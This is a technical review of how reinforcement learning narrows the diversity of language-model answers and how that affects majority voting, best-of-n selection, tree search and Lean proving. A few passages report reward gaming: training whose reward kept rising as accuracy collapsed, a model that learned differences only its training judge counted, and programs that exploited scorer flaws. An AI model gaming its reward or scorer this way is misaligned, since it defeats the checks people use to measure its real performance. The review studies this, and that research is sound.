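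Wrong answers often differ from one another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable rewards, describes training that treated the majority answer in each group of rollouts as correct and rewarded every rollout that matched it. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because wrong rollouts rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward. Even when wrong answers differ, though, the right answer isn't guaranteed to be the most common one. The survey also cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024.

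### Voting across the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues tested voting on 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. One is the base model, three are successive stages of Think, the reasoning version, and three are stages of Instruct, which answers without a written chain of reasoning. The other six, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a mixture. They used 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics to short stories and contested moral questions.

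Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and tasks usually had about 500 prompts. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, and using 0.6 lowered its diversity of meaning by 11% on average, a small effect compared with the losses from training. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so their diversity figures describe the answers a user would see. Two Think answers that count as near-identical may have come from quite different reasoning, but the vote uses only their final results.

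The table compares the base model with the finished Think model on four tasks. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of a short program, and in TruthfulQA, it answers questions that invite a popular misconception.

| Task | Base, one answer | Base, vote of 16 | Think, one answer | Think, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.0% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH, geometry | 20.5% | 24.6% | about 51% | 55.3% |
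| CRUXEval | 16.4% | 36.0% | 15.8% | 29.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26 and Think's by 0.4, or two problems out of 500. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. Every model in the study solved between 94% and 97% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, so voting could add only one to four points to Think's score. This is a simpler explanation than the one Karouzos and colleagues give, which is that Think's answers lack diversity, and sixteen near-identical correct answers carry no more information than one. The geometry problems left more room, and Think gained about as much from voting on them as the base model did.

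A better test compares models with similar accuracy. One of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each answered about 49% of the algebra problems in MATH correctly. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers, and it gained 15 points from majority voting, while the Think model gained 7. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the diversity of correct answers determines how much a model benefits from repeated sampling.

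Their own figures for the base model count against that conclusion. It answered 50% of the same problems correctly, and its correct answers were as diverse as the RL-Zero model's, with an average distance in meaning of 0.119 for both, yet it gained only 9 points from voting. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts, fits the three gains better. It was 68% for the Think model without reasoning, 76% for the base model and 79% for the RL-Zero model, the same order as their gains. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but the arithmetic of voting is also a reason to look at how probability is divided between right and wrong answers.

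### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost diversity was variety among wrong answers. The table shows the share of the drop that remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers.

| Task | Share of lost diversity that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

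These percentages are rough. Dividing the averages reported for the finished Think model gives larger shares, about 70% in mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The share on HumanEval is very low because the base model solved only 14% of those tasks in 16 attempts, so nearly all the variety it could lose was among incorrect programs.

Removing errors affects voting more than the real narrowing does. Voting improves accuracy by discarding scattered mistakes, so training that prevents those mistakes leaves fewer to discard. Real narrowing among correct answers does not directly hurt the vote. There was also little variety to lose on GSM8K. The base model's eight or nine correct answers per problem included an estimated 1.7 effectively different ones, and the Think model's roughly fifteen included 1.3. So small a difference can hardly explain a 24-point gap in what voting adds.

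### The gain and the final score

The gain from voting should be read alongside the final scores. On GSM8K, a majority vote over sixteen base-model answers scored 80.4%, while a single answer from the Think model scored 93.0%. The base model was therefore less accurate even after gaining 24 points from voting. Part of the Think model's improvement comes from the reasoning traces of two stronger teacher models, so training did more than teach it to match the base model's vote with one answer. The RL-Zero models, which trained without such traces, scored between 75% and 84% with voting, close to the base model's 80.4%, and their single answers scored far below the base model's vote.

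Sixteen short answers may also use no more computation than one long chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, compared token use as well as accuracy on 366 competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model without reasoning training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens per answer. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although the 16 answers used more tokens in total than R1 did. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. The models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a good reasoning model can score much higher with one answer than a weaker model does with a vote.

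Among the Olmo 3 results, those on CRUXEval look most like a real loss. The Think model had almost the same single-answer accuracy as the base model, but its majority-vote accuracy was 6.6 points lower. The Instruct model had slightly higher single-answer accuracy than the base model, at 18.0%, but voting raised it to only 21.0%, compared with 36.0% for the base model. Yet both trained models did better on pass@16, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts is right. Think scored 65.5% and Instruct 76.2%, against 61.0% for the base model. Their vote accuracy was lower because other answers often outvoted the right ones.

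This case is less secure because the Think model did better on CRUXEval with its reasoning switched off. In that mode it scored 27.7% with one answer and 44.2% with a vote, both above the base model. Tracing a program step by step should help a model predict its output, so the lower score with reasoning may come from answer length or from the way the test extracts results. Either problem would also lower the score with a vote.

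On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception each question tests, and that narrowing amplifies this error. The convergence is plausible, but the figures give little support to the claim about narrowing. Voting lowered the base model's score by 1.4 points and the far narrower Think model's by 1.7. The largest drop, 4 points, was for an RL-Zero model that had kept almost all of the base model's diversity on this task. The misconceptions evidently came from pretraining and were already the most common answers before any narrowing began.

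Training can also make a wrong answer the most common one, most easily when the model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. Such training sometimes works well with a small set of problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run that raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. But in several studies the training collapsed. In one, the accuracy of the rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising, because agreement earned the reward whether or not the answer was right. Majority voting then almost always picks a wrong answer, because nearly all the outputs agree on one. An outside check can prevent this. When one group accepted a majority answer only if it passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, three models did about as well on average over nine test sets as when they were rewarded for matching the true answers.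 One of them averaged 35.40% with the Lean check and 35.56% with true answers.

### Reasoning models that still gain

Narrowing by itself leaves the score of a large vote unchanged, but reinforcement learning can raise it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH. The model had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison leaves out anything lost in that earlier stage. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the vote but not pass@k, which means that on some problems the right answer was already among the samples and became the most common one. This better ranking of answers is what majority voting needs, but DeepSeek saw the result as a limitation because it interpreted the gain as an improvement in ranking rather than in underlying ability. It suspected the cause was that its training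 questions all came from the fine-tuning stage.

Majority voting still helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero a good deal after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Its single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a vote over 64 samples raised it to 86.7%. Another table in *DeepSeek-R1* puts the single-answer figure at 77.9%, so voting added either 16 points or 9. Voting raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of R1's 64 samples was right on 27 problems (90.0%), so a perfect checker would have solved only one more than the vote. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no voting score for the base model, so we can't tell from it whether the gain from voting shrank with training.

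Distilled models can also keep a large gain from majority voting if the problems are hard enough. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) includes 64-sample votes by the 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Test set | One answer | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.4% | 80.6% |
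| AIME 2025 | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 36.4% | 40.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 36.5% | 50.1% |
| Average | 49.8% | 59.6% |

The average score after voting nearly matches the 60.8% that R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, scores with a single answer. Olmo 3 Think also learned from reasoning traces, some of them R1's, but gained almost nothing from voting on GSM8K. The difference in difficulty between the tests explains much of this contrast.

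The gain from voting can differ widely even between two models in the same study. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 14 to 16 points from a 256-sample vote after reinforcement learning, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics gained 1 point on one set of problems and 7 on the other. The specialised model's single answers were more accurate, but with voting the two models scored within about a point of each other on both sets. Here too, the larger gain mostly reflects weaker single answers.

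Plain majority voting has performed well against more elaborate uses of the same samples. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared it with best-of-n, repeated revision and mixtures of several models' answers on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Voting performed better for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

*LoHoSearch* (2026) shows where majority voting falls short. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on questions that require long chains of web searches. The model was right 9.3% of the time with one attempt, but at least one of 16 attempts was right for 38.3% of the questions. Choosing the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 24.6% accuracy, better than either a plain or a weighted vote. So a recent reasoning model can still produce useful variety on a hard task, but the right answer may be too rare to win a vote.

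Another way to recover a correct minority answer is to have a model read all the attempts before giving a final answer. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports that this consistently beat voting. In a test on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each, the final answer was right more than 98% of the time when over half of the attempts were right. The model also corrected some answers when fewer than half of the attempts were right, though about 1,400 questions remained unsolved. Voting would have made some of those corrections too, since a right answer given in 40% of attempts can still be the most common.

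### Training with the vote in mind

Standard training doesn't take into account whether an answer already wins the vote. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, give the example of a right answer with a probability of 35% whose strongest rival has 10%. The right answer will win, yet ordinary fine-tuning treats 35% as a large error and keeps pushing it toward 100%, which the vote doesn't require.

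Their remedy is to weight each training example by how much it can still affect the vote. They approximate winning as reaching at least k right answers among N samples, which has probability

P = Σ C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i from k to N

and multiply the usual fine-tuning update by (p/P) · dP/dp, the percentage change in P for a 1% change in p. With N = 16 and k = 6, for instance, the weight is about 2.5 when p is one third, 0.24 when p is 60%, and practically zero when p is 90%. The fixed threshold is a simplification, because the number of right answers needed to win really depends on how the wrong ones are divided.

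Ousherovitch and Tewari tested vote-aware training on MATH problems with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model. After ordinary fine-tuning, 64 votes raised accuracy only from 21.9% to 23.9%. After vote-aware training with N = 16, they raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the advantage is only suggestive. Training with N = 64 helped less, giving 24.9% accuracy at 64 votes, which Ousherovitch and Tewari attribute partly to noisier updates.

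A different approach changes which rollouts the model learns from. The method in Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, starts with a few independent rollouts per problem and uses their failure rate to decide how much further to search. On harder problems, it returns to more of the sentences where the model was least certain and samples more new continuations from each. Branches that lead toward correct answers get a bonus for differing from other branches from the same point, and the bonus shrinks to zero during training.

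They applied the method to a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, with 8 votes per problem on MATH500 and 64 on the others. Voting added 7.2 points to an average accuracy of 22.4%, the largest gain among the methods compared. Ordinary GRPO started lower, at 20.7%, and gained less, so its final score was also lower. Yu and colleagues attribute the tree-trained model's advantage to its wider coverage, an average pass@k of 54.9% against 48.2% for GRPO. But voting selects the most common answer, so the training must also have made the right answer the most common one on some problems. They did not test voting on a larger model or outside mathematics.

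## What happens to best-of-n selection and tree search?

Narrowing reduces how much best-of-n selection improves on a model's average answer, roughly in proportion to the loss of spread. The trained model may still give the better final answer if training raised its average enough. Tree search needs variety more, because it can explore only the steps the model proposes. But when DeepSeek ran the same tree search with a theorem prover before and after reinforcement learning, the trained prover did better on one test set and about equally well on another.

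### Why the best sample depends on the spread

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n samples, so its result depends on how far the better samples rise above the average. Suppose that the scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the score measures true quality. The expected score of the best sample then exceeds the average by σ · M(n), where

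M(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. The product n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) is the density for one draw landing at x while the other n − 1 land below it. M(n) is 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The best of 16 samples therefore lies about 1.77σ above the average. If narrowing cuts σ from 1 to 0.3, the gain from selection falls from 1.77 to 0.53.

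Drawing more samples does little to make up for this, because M(n) cannot exceed √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. The proof is short:

1. For any positive t, the function e^(tx) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality e^(t·M(n)) is at most the average of e^(t·max), where max is the largest of the n draws.
2. The largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, and the average of e^(tx) for one standard normal draw is e^(t²/2). Hence e^(t·M(n)) ≤ n · e^(t²/2).
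3. Taking logarithms gives M(n) ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

With an unchanged average, the narrowed model would need hundreds of millions of samples to match the original model's best of 16.

Training usually raises the average score too. If it adds 1 to the average while cutting σ to 0.3, the narrowed model has a higher expected best score than the original with up to eight samples, but a lower one with nine or more. The normal curve suits graded scores, such as a program's speed or the share of tests it passes. For answers that are either right or wrong, pass@n is the appropriate measure.

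### When the scorer makes mistakes

Most scorers are imperfect. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation τ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and on average a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of any lead in score is a real lead in quality. The expected gain in quality is therefore M(n) · σ²/√(σ² + τ²). With σ and τ both equal to 1, the expected gain from best-of-16 is 1.25. If σ falls to 0.3 and τ stays at 1, the gain drops to 0.15, because the differences in score now come mostly from errors. If near-identical answers also get near-identical errors, so that τ falls to 0.3 as well, the gain is 0.37.

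Extra samples never do harm in this simple model, but real scorers sometimes rate a flawed answer above a right one, and a more varied language model is more likely to produce such an answer. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 2% are wrong but score above every right answer, and the other 58% are wrong and score below every right answer. Best-of-n succeeds only if the samples include a right answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.98^n − 0.58^n. Accuracy rises from 40% with one sample to 85% with six, then falls to 72% with 16 and 27% with 64. Researchers call this decline over-optimization of the scorer.

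Narrowing can reduce this kind of error. If training lowered the flawed answer's probability to 0.1%, the best of 64 would be right 94% of the time. But if training uses the same flawed scorer as its reward, the flawed answer becomes more common and narrowing makes the problem worse.

Lee and colleagues saw a scorer fail in this way when they tried to train a 3-billion-parameter model to use varied methods. They rewarded the model for correct solutions that a language-model judge sorted into different approaches. The number of approaches fell by 18% during training according to that judge, but by 38% according to a separate judge not used in training. The second judge also counted fewer approaches than after ordinary GRPO. The model had evidently learned to produce differences that only the first judge counted.

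### Selection among more varied samples

Dang and colleagues tested selection on MATH500 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared the last checkpoint of a long supervised fine-tuning run with a model that gave more varied answers, made by averaging the weights of that checkpoint and an early one. The more varied model scored 5 to 7 points higher whether they chose answers by majority vote or with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Its single answers were also more accurate, so variety explains only part of the lead. The comparison does not cover reinforcement learning.

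A 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues varied the number of approaches while holding accuracy constant. They used 469 mathematics problems that a model could solve in at least three distinct ways. GPT-5.2 wrote a short plan for each approach, and a solver model wrote several solutions following each plan. The researchers then built sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that followed one, two or four plans. They chose the plans at random, so a single solution was equally likely to be right however many plans its set followed.

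The table shows the results for sets of 16. For best-of-n, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model rated each step of a solution, and the lowest rating was the solution's score.

| Solver model | Approaches | Majority vote | Best-of-16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1 | 58.1% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 69.3% |
| | 4 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 77.0% |
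| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 65.2% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| | 4 | 71.6% | 78.8% | 89.2% |

Using four approaches instead of one added between 4.5 and 12.4 points. With Llama, a vote over four solutions from four approaches scored 45.6%, slightly more than a vote over 16 solutions from one approach.

Mixing approaches can make a set of solutions more likely to include a right one. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 40% of the time and another never does. If one approach is chosen at random for all four solutions, the set includes a right one 43.5% of the time on average, compared with 64% if two solutions come from each approach. In general, the chance that an evenly mixed set contains no right solution is the geometric mean of the chances for the single-approach sets, which is never larger than their ordinary average.

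The extra variety did not make the reward model's choices worse. Best-of-16 fell short of pass@16 by 11 to 23 points with one approach and by 10 to 22 points with four approaches. Drawing more samples widened this gap. For Llama with one approach, it grew from 12 points with four samples to 23 points with 16.

These gains probably overstate how much models lose from narrowing in practice. The experiment used only problems with several workable approaches. By the same filter, such problems make up 33% of the MATH training set and 49% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but under 1% of GSM8K. The plans also came from a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, more approaches still helped, though the improvement for best-of-16 was not statistically significant. With ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model lost only about half an approach on average, much less than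 a drop from four to one.

### Selection with an exact scorer

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after GRPO on tasks where a program computes the score exactly. In the maze task, the model writes a route through a grid. A route that misses the exit scores zero, and one that reaches it also earns points for collecting gold and diamonds and for avoiding lava. The gold and the diamonds lie near opposite corners, and one route can't visit both corners because they are too far apart. The questions in MuSiQue and EUREQA take several linked steps to answer, and ToolRL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Scores run from 0 to 1.

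| Task | Starting model, best of 3 | Starting model, best of 30 | GRPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| MuSiQue | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.711 | 0.728 |
| EUREQA | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| ToolRL | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.921 | 0.925 |

In the maze, the GRPO model gained nothing from 27 more attempts, because its routes through a given maze all had nearly the same result. The starting model overtook it with five attempts. With 30 attempts, the starting model came close to 0.75, the score for collecting everything from one corner and reaching the exit without touching lava.

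On the other three tasks, GRPO raised the average score so much that the lost spread made no difference within 30 attempts. On ToolRL, the starting model had hardly any spread to lose because nearly all its attempts had similarly low scores. Narrowing did a lot of harm only where the starting model already produced excellent answers now and then.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained models with a method designed for selecting the best of several answers. The model writes three answers in one response, which are scored under many random weightings of the parts of the score. The reward is the average, across weightings, of the best answer's score. Three answers with different strengths therefore get a higher reward than three copies of one answer. With 30 attempts, this method beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 0.10 on MuSiQue and 0.16 in the maze, though its maze score of 0.593 was still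 well below the starting model's 0.714. On a test of general chat responses, where the same answer was nearly always best on every part of the score, the method did no better than ordinary training.

### How search over partial solutions works

Best-of-n selection chooses among complete answers, while tree search scores partial ones and uses the remaining computation to extend those that look promising. In beam search, a program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, say four. The model proposes several next steps for each, a scorer rates the results, and the program keeps the best four and repeats.

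Searching step by step can make a weak model much stronger. Suppose a solution takes five steps, the model proposes the right next step 10% of the time, and the scorer always recognizes it. A single complete attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A search that draws 16 proposals at each step has a 36% chance of finding all five right steps, using 80 proposals in total.

By the same arithmetic, the search almost always succeeds if training raises the probability of the right step to 50%. If training lowers that probability to 0.1% at just one of the five steps, the search gets past that step only 1.6% of the time. Better scoring does not help when the right step is missing from the samples being scored.

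The search can also run out of alternatives if most proposals express one idea in different words. These near-duplicates get similar scores, so they can fill all four places in the beam, leaving nothing else to try if the idea fails.

Formal theorem proving is a good test of tree search because a proof checker removes most of the scoring problem. In Lean, a proof is a list of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. Lean checks every step, so it can confirm a finished proof and find the first error in a faulty one, but it can't determine whether a valid partial proof can be completed.

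*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter prover, describes a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against neglected ones. Each point in the tree, or node, stands for a partial proof. The search repeats three operations:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of W/N + √(2 ln T / N). N is the number of earlier visits to the branch, W is the total reward from them, and T is the number of visits to all branches at that point. The first term favors branches that have paid off and the second favors those with few visits. The program may also stop at any node and expand it.
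2. Expansion. The model receives the partial proof and Lean's description of what remains to be proved, and writes the rest. If Lean finds an error, the program cuts the proof there and adds the valid tactics before it to the tree.
3. Backpropagation. The program updates the visits and rewards along the path it took.

Finished proofs are too rare to guide the search, so DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 whenever an expansion added at least one new node. Older visits count for progressively less, so a part of the tree where the model only repeats itself soon loses priority. This limits the computation wasted on near-duplicates, but the search still cannot try a tactic that the model never writes.

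### Tree search before and after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran this search with its prover after supervised fine-tuning and again after GRPO. The table compares the search with independent sampling at the same number of generated proofs per theorem. The MiniF2F test set has 244 theorems, from high-school exercises to competition problems, and the ProofNet test set has 186 from undergraduate textbooks.

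| Test set and budget | Fine-tuned, independent | Fine-tuned, tree | GRPO, independent | GRPO, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 3,200 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| miniF2F, 25,600 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| miniF2F, 102,400 | 57.4% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| ProofNet, 25,600 | 23.7% | 25.8% | 23.7% | 25.3% |

On miniF2F, the GRPO model led at every budget. At the largest budget, the search gained it six theorems, compared with four for the fine-tuned model. If GRPO had removed many useful branches, the fine-tuned model should have caught up. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the prover's underlying ability, which it had not found in its earlier work on informal mathematics.

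The ProofNet results support that conclusion less well. With 128 independent attempts, the GRPO model solved 18.2% of the theorems and the fine-tuned model solved 15.9%, but the GRPO model no longer led at 25,600 attempts. With tree search, the fine-tuned model solved one more theorem than the GRPO model.

Even with 102,400 proof attempts per theorem, tree search raised the GRPO model's score by only 2.5 points over independent sampling. Without the reward for new nodes, the increase was 0.9 points. DeepSeek reported no tree search results for the pretrained base model. With independent sampling, that model proved 42.2% of miniF2F in 6,400 attempts per theorem, while the GRPO model proved 50.0% in 32.

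### Lean provers that open every proof the same way

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested the same GRPO-trained prover on miniF2F and found that doubling independent attempts from 32 to 64 proved no more theorems. Burton then gave successive attempts different openings from a fixed list of 15. One let the prover choose how to start, and the others each supplied the first tactic or tactics of the proof. Later attempts also included a short hint in words.

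| Attempts per theorem | Same prompt each time | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 theorems | 55 theorems |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

The prover's own opening tactics varied very little, so the near-duplicate problem appeared at the first branch of the tree. For 49% of the theorems, all its attempts began with the same tactic, and the median number of different first tactics per theorem was only two in up to 64 attempts.

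Varying the prompt without suggesting a method did not help. With 16 attempts, the model proved 38 theorems when the instructions were rephrased, the same as with the fixed prompt, and only 25 when irrelevant comments were added. Hints in words alone raised the number to 48. Some of the openings are automatic tactics that can finish an easy proof by themselves, but this explained only about one in eight of the new proofs Burton checked.

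Most of the recovered theorems were easy. Of the net gain of 17 with 16 attempts, 15 came from theorems that two other provers solved in at least three of their four test runs. None came from the 117 theorems that those provers never solved.

The same intervention lowered Goedel-Prover's average over three runs with 16 attempts from 97.7 theorems to 87.7. That prover had only supervised fine-tuning. A newer DeepSeek prover trained by reinforcement learning improved only from 126 to 127, though it solved three theorems that no prover had solved from a fixed prompt. Burton suggests that reinforcement learning makes a prover stop using openings that remain available after supervised fine-tuning.

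As Burton acknowledges, the weakest prover may have gained the most because the two stronger ones had less to gain, and this simpler explanation fits about as well. Goedel-Prover also solved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with 16, so a plateau isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Because the experiment included only one fine-tuned prover, it can't separate the effect of the type of training from that of the prover's strength.

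Burton's results also conflict with DeepSeek's. Burton reports that the base model proved nothing, and concludes that reinforcement learning created the ability to prove theorems and then narrowed it. But DeepSeek's base model proved 29.7% of miniF2F in 128 attempts when its prompt included three example proofs, and supervised fine-tuning raised the prover to 48.2% in 32 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Most of the ability came from these earlier stages.

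The GRPO-trained prover scored 50.0% with 32 attempts in DeepSeek's test and 17.2% in Burton's. DeepSeek had the model reason in words before each step, sampled at a temperature of 1 rather than 0.6, and allowed proofs twice as long. Burton's test conditions may therefore have suppressed some of the ability that the varied openings recovered. The plateau is also weak evidence by itself, since it comes from one run. In DeepSeek's test, going from 32 to 64 attempts added only 0.7 points, or fewer than two theorems, but the score kept rising slowly up to 102,400 attempts.

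### Keeping every correct proof

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a prover to match a different target, which they defined by removing the incorrect proofs from the starting model's distribution and rescaling the rest. If the starting model produces only two correct proofs of a theorem, a common one with a probability of 30% and a rare one with 2%, the target gives them 93.75% and 6.25%. The rare proof becomes more likely, and no correct proof disappears.

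Training can only approximate this target, and the result depends on how it measures the remaining error. Let p be the target and π the model. Two standard measures are

reverse KL = Σ π log(π/p) and forward KL = Σ p log(p/π)

Reverse KL can stay small when the model loses a correct proof. If the model drops the rare proof and always writes the common one, reverse KL is only 0.06, while forward KL is infinite. Forward KL can stay small when the model writes wrong proofs. If the model keeps both correct proofs in the right ratio but gives 10% of its probability to wrong ones, forward KL is 0.11, while reverse KL is infinite.

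Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a softened version of this target. Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of measures running from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. They started from DeepSeek's fine-tuned prover, trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested it on 200 others from the same collection.

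GRPO had much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model had overtaken it by pass@16. Setting α to 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of all the methods compared, and a pass@1 well above the starting model's but below GRPO's. Values of α close to 1 matched GRPO's pass@1. The best choice therefore depends on how many attempts a user can make.

After GRPO training, the model also could no longer solve some hard problems within 256 attempts, while training with α at 0.25 had this effect on only three problems. On one problem the researchers examined, all 16 proofs from the GRPO model were identical. A tree search with such a model would have almost no alternatives to explore, although Kruszewski and colleagues tested only independent attempts.

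DeepSeek's GRPO run began from the same fine-tuned prover and stayed ahead of it on miniF2F even with 102,400 attempts, so reinforcement learning on proofs doesn't always lose coverage this early. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Kruszewski et al. left out of their standard GRPO run, probably explains part of the difference. When they added a strong penalty, GRPO kept most of its coverage but gained less in pass@1. The two runs were also tested on different problems.

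### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of complete programs with their scores. It repeatedly prompts the model to improve on some of the better ones and adds the results to the pool. The changing prompts add some variety that independent sampling lacks, but the model still has to generate something new.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, an open program of this kind, on 32 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared a 7-billion-parameter coding model after GRPO with the same model after their own diversity-preserving training. Neither version had solved any of the problems in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds of search, the GRPO model soon stopped solving new problems, while the model trained for diversity kept finding solutions. The GRPO model had the higher pass@1, so its weakness appeared only with many attempts. They did not run the search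 with the model from before reinforcement learning, so the test does not show whether GRPO made evolutionary search worse.

It is also unclear how much such a search adds to plain sampling. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 600 runs covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods. Earlier comparisons had matched methods by the number of candidate programs, which gave evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. After the reanalysis matched the tokens and removed programs that exploited flaws in the scorer, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one task, it still led by 23% to 28%. On most of these tasks, independent sampling did nearly as well as evolution, and it relies entirely on the variety in the model's own outputs.

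There is still little direct evidence on search. DeepSeek's experiment compares a fine-tuned model with its GRPO-trained version, and the OpenEvolve test compares two kinds of reinforcement learning. Neither includes a pretrained base model, which produces the most varied outputs but also makes the most mistakes.

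## Can the lost diversity be recovered without retraining?

Some of the lost diversity can be recovered without retraining. A narrowed model can often still complete solutions that it no longer starts, so giving it a different opening recovers some of them. Raising the temperature also recovers some variety but lowers accuracy. Switching off the written reasoning recovers almost none. Several of the more successful remedies get their variety from outside the narrowed model, for example from an earlier checkpoint or the base model.

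### Raising the temperature

A sampling program can flatten a model's token distribution by setting the temperature, T, above 1. Before drawing each token, it raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Narrowing can be modeled as raising the probability of each whole answer to a power greater than 1. A higher temperature doesn't exactly reverse this because it acts on single tokens, and it makes wrong tokens more likely at the many points where only one choice is right.

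Suppose a model chooses a rare but valid method 1% of the time. Whichever method it chooses, the solution takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 increases both probabilities to 9.1%. The model now chooses the rare method nine times as often, but its overall accuracy, which depends on getting all 20 steps right, falls from 82% to 15%. Correct solutions by the rare method rise only from 0.8% of samples to 1.3%.

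Dang and colleagues found this trade-off in a Gemma model fine-tuned on GSM8K. At a temperature of 1.5, the model's success rates were more even across problems, which helps pass@k, but its average error rose. Min-p sampling, which excludes tokens far less likely than the top one, did not remove the trade-off.

They then estimated how much better the same model could do with an ideal sampling method, which would return its most probable distinct answers. With four attempts, ordinary sampling found a right answer to 67% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 83% for the ideal method. (The main text gives these figures for Gemma, but the appendix gives them for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.) Tuning the temperature and the cutoffs for unlikely tokens did not raise the 67%.

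Those figures are the best from any checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, the ideal method still scored 81%, so the right answer was usually still among the model's four most probable ones. Some of the gap would exist even without narrowing, because independent samples repeat likely answers. The ideal method is only a point of comparison, since finding a model's most probable answers takes many samples.

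### Switching off the written reasoning

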